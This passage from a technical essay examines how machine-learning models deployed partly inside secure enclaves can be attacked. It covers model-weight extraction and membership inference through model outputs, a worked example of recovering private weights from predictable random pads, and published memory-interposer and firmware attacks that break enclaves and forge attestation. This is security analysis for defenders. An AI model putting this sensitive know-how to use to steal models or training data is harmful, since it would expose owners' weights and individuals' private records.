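Differential privacy protects individual training records, not the model. An owner who trains with ε = 1 could publish all the weights and the limit on membership inference would still hold, even though extraction would then be trivial. A circuit-board classifier is valuable because of patterns shared by thousands of pictures, and differential privacy is designed to let a model learn those patterns. Canetti and Karchmer describe their kind of secrecy, which hides a function from third parties, as orthogonal to differential privacy.

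Preventing someone from extracting the model does not protect the records. The "name and shame" program returns a single bit, which is too little to build a useful classifier but completely exposes one person. An owner who needs to protect both the model and the records has to show separately that each is protected.

### When an app returns more than a label

Most studies of split deployments assume that the app returns a single label. A label from ten categories carries at most 3.3 bits. The slices in the smaller transformers that Li and colleagues tested had about 147,000 weights before pruning, or 1.2 million bits at 8 bits per weight. If every setting of those weights were equally likely, an attacker would need at least 350,000 labels to identify the right one. An answer with ten 32-bit probabilities carries up to 320 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 3,700 answers. In practice,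 an attacker could need many more queries than this minimum to recover the weights, but needs far fewer to roughly copy the model's behaviour.

Probabilities also make both attacks simpler. LiRA can use the confidence directly. For extraction, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the network's raw scores for those labels, so the attacker can measure slopes instead of searching for bends. Ito and colleagues note that by early 2026 other researchers had already completely extracted trained networks from raw scores. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would interfere with measuring slopes but might not stop membership inference, because the confidences of 99.6% and 88% in the LiRA example would still be easy to tell apart.

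Each token that a text-generating app outputs is a label chosen from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so one answer reveals many labels. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attacker can also estimate those probabilities by repeating a prompt. With 10,000 repetitions, he can estimate a probability of 10% to within about 0.3 percentage points. He can also train a surrogate model directly on the prompts and answers.

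A model that generates text poses a further risk to its training data, because it may repeat passages it has memorised. Carlini and colleagues describe membership inference as the basis of attacks that recover training examples. An attacker can have the model generate many passages, then use membership inference to pick out those that probably came from the private data. Unlike the insurer, who already had the scan, this attacker doesn't need to have the record beforehand.

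The label-only assumption fits the Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked, but not an assistant that writes text on a phone. The black-box baselines for masked language models come largely from classification tasks such as sorting film reviews. For a text-writing assistant, even a perfect split guarantees only that an attacker learns no more from the GPU than from the model's answers alone, and these studies did not measure how much those answers reveal.

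## What a proof assumes about the enclave

The proof for TEESlice covers what the GPU sees. It takes the rest of the machine on trust, as does every other security argument for a split deployment. The assumptions are:

- Nobody outside the enclave can read its memory, which holds the private weights, the pads and the keys.
- Nobody outside can predict its random numbers.
- The program running in the enclave matches the protocol in the proof.
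- The enclave's timing, and the order in which it reads memory, reveal nothing secret.

An owner who installs the model remotely also assumes that only a real enclave can pass attestation, because the private weights go to whichever machine passes.

The main papers state their assumptions about the enclave openly, usually in a sentence or two. Li and colleagues write that they "do not consider physical attacks" and that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, "are out of our consideration". Zhou and colleagues place side channels "outside the scope of this work", along with transient-execution attacks, which exploit work that a processor starts early and then discards. *SpliTEE* assumes that computation in the enclave "cannot be eavesdropped".

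### What happens when one assumption fails

Suppose an enclave generates its pads with AES but uses its start-up time, in seconds, as the seed. A customer who knows which day it started has only 86,400 seeds to try. The first layer's input is his own picture, so he can subtract it from the first padded message to get the first pad, then look for the seed that produces it. With that seed, he can calculate every pad and read the activations.

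He can then solve for the private weights, as with Conv2 in the toy network. Suppose a slice has two weights, a and b, and the customer works out that it turned activations of (10, 7) into 41 and, for another picture, (12, 4) into 36. Then

10a + 7b = 41

12a + 4b = 36

and the only solution is a = 2, b = 3. Every step of the secrecy proof is still correct, and AES is unbroken. The proof does not apply to this enclave because its pads were predictable.

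### Attacks through the memory

Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and a memory module. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Both worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the WireTap group's later attack on current DDR5 servers. The latest attack is *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

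| Attack | Cost of equipment | Enclaves affected | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Ability to read and change SGX memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | Under $200 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged attestation, with less effect on AMD |

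All four attacks need physical access, but only briefly. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted the key within 45 minutes, and an article quoted by Schneier reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software (for DDRop, see SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*). Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000.

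The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Chuang and colleagues call the repeating ciphertext a step back from SGX on personal computers, one Intel accepted to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

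A stolen attestation key is worse for a model's owner than one leaky machine, because an attacker can use the key to make an unprotected computer pass as an enclave, and the owner will send that computer the private weights. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check by forging the processor's attestation and presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran the work without protection.

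The chipmakers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's "out of scope statement". In its notice on the two earlier attacks, Intel adds that an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives some extra protection against Battering RAM, and that anyone relying on a machine should know how well it is physically protected. AMD plans no mitigation for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article.

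### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that gives whoever controls an AMD server's firmware full access to the memory of protected virtual machines and lets them forge attestation. The attack worked every time, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* in Tom's Hardware. AMD's threat model covers this attack because it treats that firmware as untrusted, and AMD issued updates.

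*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can probably claim to run patched firmware without doing so.

Side channels usually reveal less, but they are harder to rule out. TDXRay, a research tool, traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. SNPeek does similar work on AMD's enclaves and automatically estimates how much a program leaks. In its notices on both tools, AMD says the techniques are already known and outside its threat model. It advises developers to write constant-time programs, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

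This advice suits neural networks fairly well. A plain matrix product uses the same weights in the same order whatever their values are. Wang and colleagues rely on this regularity to load a language model's weights just before they are needed. A program that skips zero weights to save time is an exception, because it reveals where the zeros are. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds that nobody has systematically studied how transformers running inside enclaves leak information through side channels.

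### When the attacker owns the machine

The makers' position is defensible for a bank that rents a server. An attacker would have to enter a guarded data centre and open the machine, and the bank can choose a provider it trusts to prevent that. Chuang and colleagues note that server enclaves depend on the operator for physical security.

In a split deployment, the attacker is the customer who operates the device. He has physical access to it, controls its operating system, and can keep trying to steal the weights for years without anyone noticing. He may need to succeed only once, because the weights are the same on every copy.

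The countermeasures now in use do not help here. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for hardware fixes unrealistic and proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each processor it keeps under guard. Checking the certificate adds about 5 milliseconds to attestation. The design assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the organisation's machines. If the attacker is a customer using their own computer, the certificate would show only that the processor is in the attacker's possession.

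The published attacks do not cover every device a customer might own, because all four interposers were built for servers with removable memory modules. Sakurai notes that SGX on personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Other attacks did break SGX, including Foreshadow, which recovered SGX keys in 2018. Intel has discontinued it on personal computers, partly for performance reasons, so an owner can't count on new home computers having the enclave that many split prototypes used.

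Phones are harder to judge. Many have their memory soldered, often on top of the processor, so fitting an interposer would take more skill. However, TrustZone controls which software can reach a region of memory but does not by itself encrypt it. If a phone has no separate memory encryption, a customer who tapped its memory lines could read the weights directly.

### Is such a proof heuristic after all?

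People trust enclaves because attacks on them have failed, but many recent attacks have succeeded. A proof that depends on an enclave therefore seems to have the same weakness as the heuristic schemes it was meant to replace.

The objection is correct about the final claim, because an owner can't prove that a model on a customer's device is safe. The owner can prove only that the GPU's view adds nothing if the enclave works as assumed. If the customer owns a server that TEE.fail or DDRop can break, that assumption is false, and the proof doesn't protect the model from a customer willing to carry out the attack.

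It does not follow that the proof is worth no more than an untested mask. A masking scheme needs the same enclave, since the enclave holds the secret order of the columns and the other keys. It also needs the mask to hold:

Pr(enclave and mask both hold) ≤ Pr(enclave holds)

Suppose an owner is 90% confident that the enclave is sound and 50% confident that the mask works if the enclave is sound. The masked model then has a 45% chance of being safe. Replacing the mask with a scheme that has a correct proof raises the chance to 90%. If the owner is only 10% confident in the enclave, the proof still raises the chance, from 5% to 10%, but the owner should not ship the model either way.

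The proof also shows engineers what to check. They can test a random number generator, compare a program with its protocol, or measure leakage with a tool such as SNPeek without knowing anything about neural networks. Repairs to the enclave are separate too, so AMD's updates for Fabricked required no change to any protocol that ran on its enclaves. In December 2025 AMD also fixed a firmware flaw that required physical access to exploit, although the flaw was outside its threat model, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. ArrowCloak, by contrast, failed because of a fault in the scheme itself, which a better enclave would not have fixed.

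This advantage is limited because a customer can refuse to install an update. The owner then has to notice this from the attestation and withhold the model, and a forged attestation would hide the missing update. The assumption about side channels is much vaguer than the others. Tests can find leaks but can't rule them out, so this part of the argument remains heuristic even when the rest is proved.

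### Running the whole model in an accelerator's enclave

If the GPU, or a phone's neural processing unit (NPU), is itself an enclave, the owner no longer has to decide what to offload. There are no masks to break and no pads to prepare. Unlike TEESlice, this approach does not need a public checkpoint that resembles the private model, so a company that trained its model from scratch can use it.

A proof must still assume that the hardware is secure, and that assumption now covers more hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect". The GPU also depends on an enclave in the main processor, and TEE.fail exploited this dependence to get past the GPU's attestation. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, while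 its Blackwell successors encrypt both.

The table compares the reported overheads. The figures for the H100 and for CCA, Arm's newer kind of enclave, come from *When Agents Handle Secrets*.

| Hardware | Reported slowdown | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 4 to 8% | For rent from Microsoft and Google in September 2025 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1 to 3% when well configured | On sale for data centres |
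| Arm CCA | 22% for inference on a device | No production hardware in September 2026 |
| TrustZone sharing a phone-class NPU | 5 to 28% for the first word, 1 to 5% for later ones | Research prototype |

The survey warns that most benchmarks stop at 70 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid tested a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s and found a speed loss of about 1.5%. Training across eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, which matters to an owner who also wants to fine-tune on private data in a rented enclave. They measured only speed and assumed that the security guarantee holds. The CCA figure presumably comes from an emulator or a development system, since Sakurai had to test on emulated hardware because real hardware was unavailable.

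On phones, the obstacle is partly that makers normally set up the NPU to start as a non-secure device. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary apps need it for tasks such as retouching photos. Their prototype gives TrustZone temporary control of the NPU for each job, using a secure driver of about 1,000 lines. The full driver and the parts of the operating system it needs come to an estimated 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a flaw. The smaller driver makes it easier to check that the enclave's code is correct.

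In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues address the weakness behind the memory attacks more directly. They designed an enclave for a separate NPU that plugs into a computer, and they assume that the attacker can read and alter everything in the NPU's external memory. The encryption uses a counter that advances with each write, so repeated data does not produce repeated ciphertext. A further check is meant to detect tampering. These additions increase chip area by 1.63% and power use by 6.6%. So far the design has run only in a simulator, and its threat model "does not consider various side-channel attacks".
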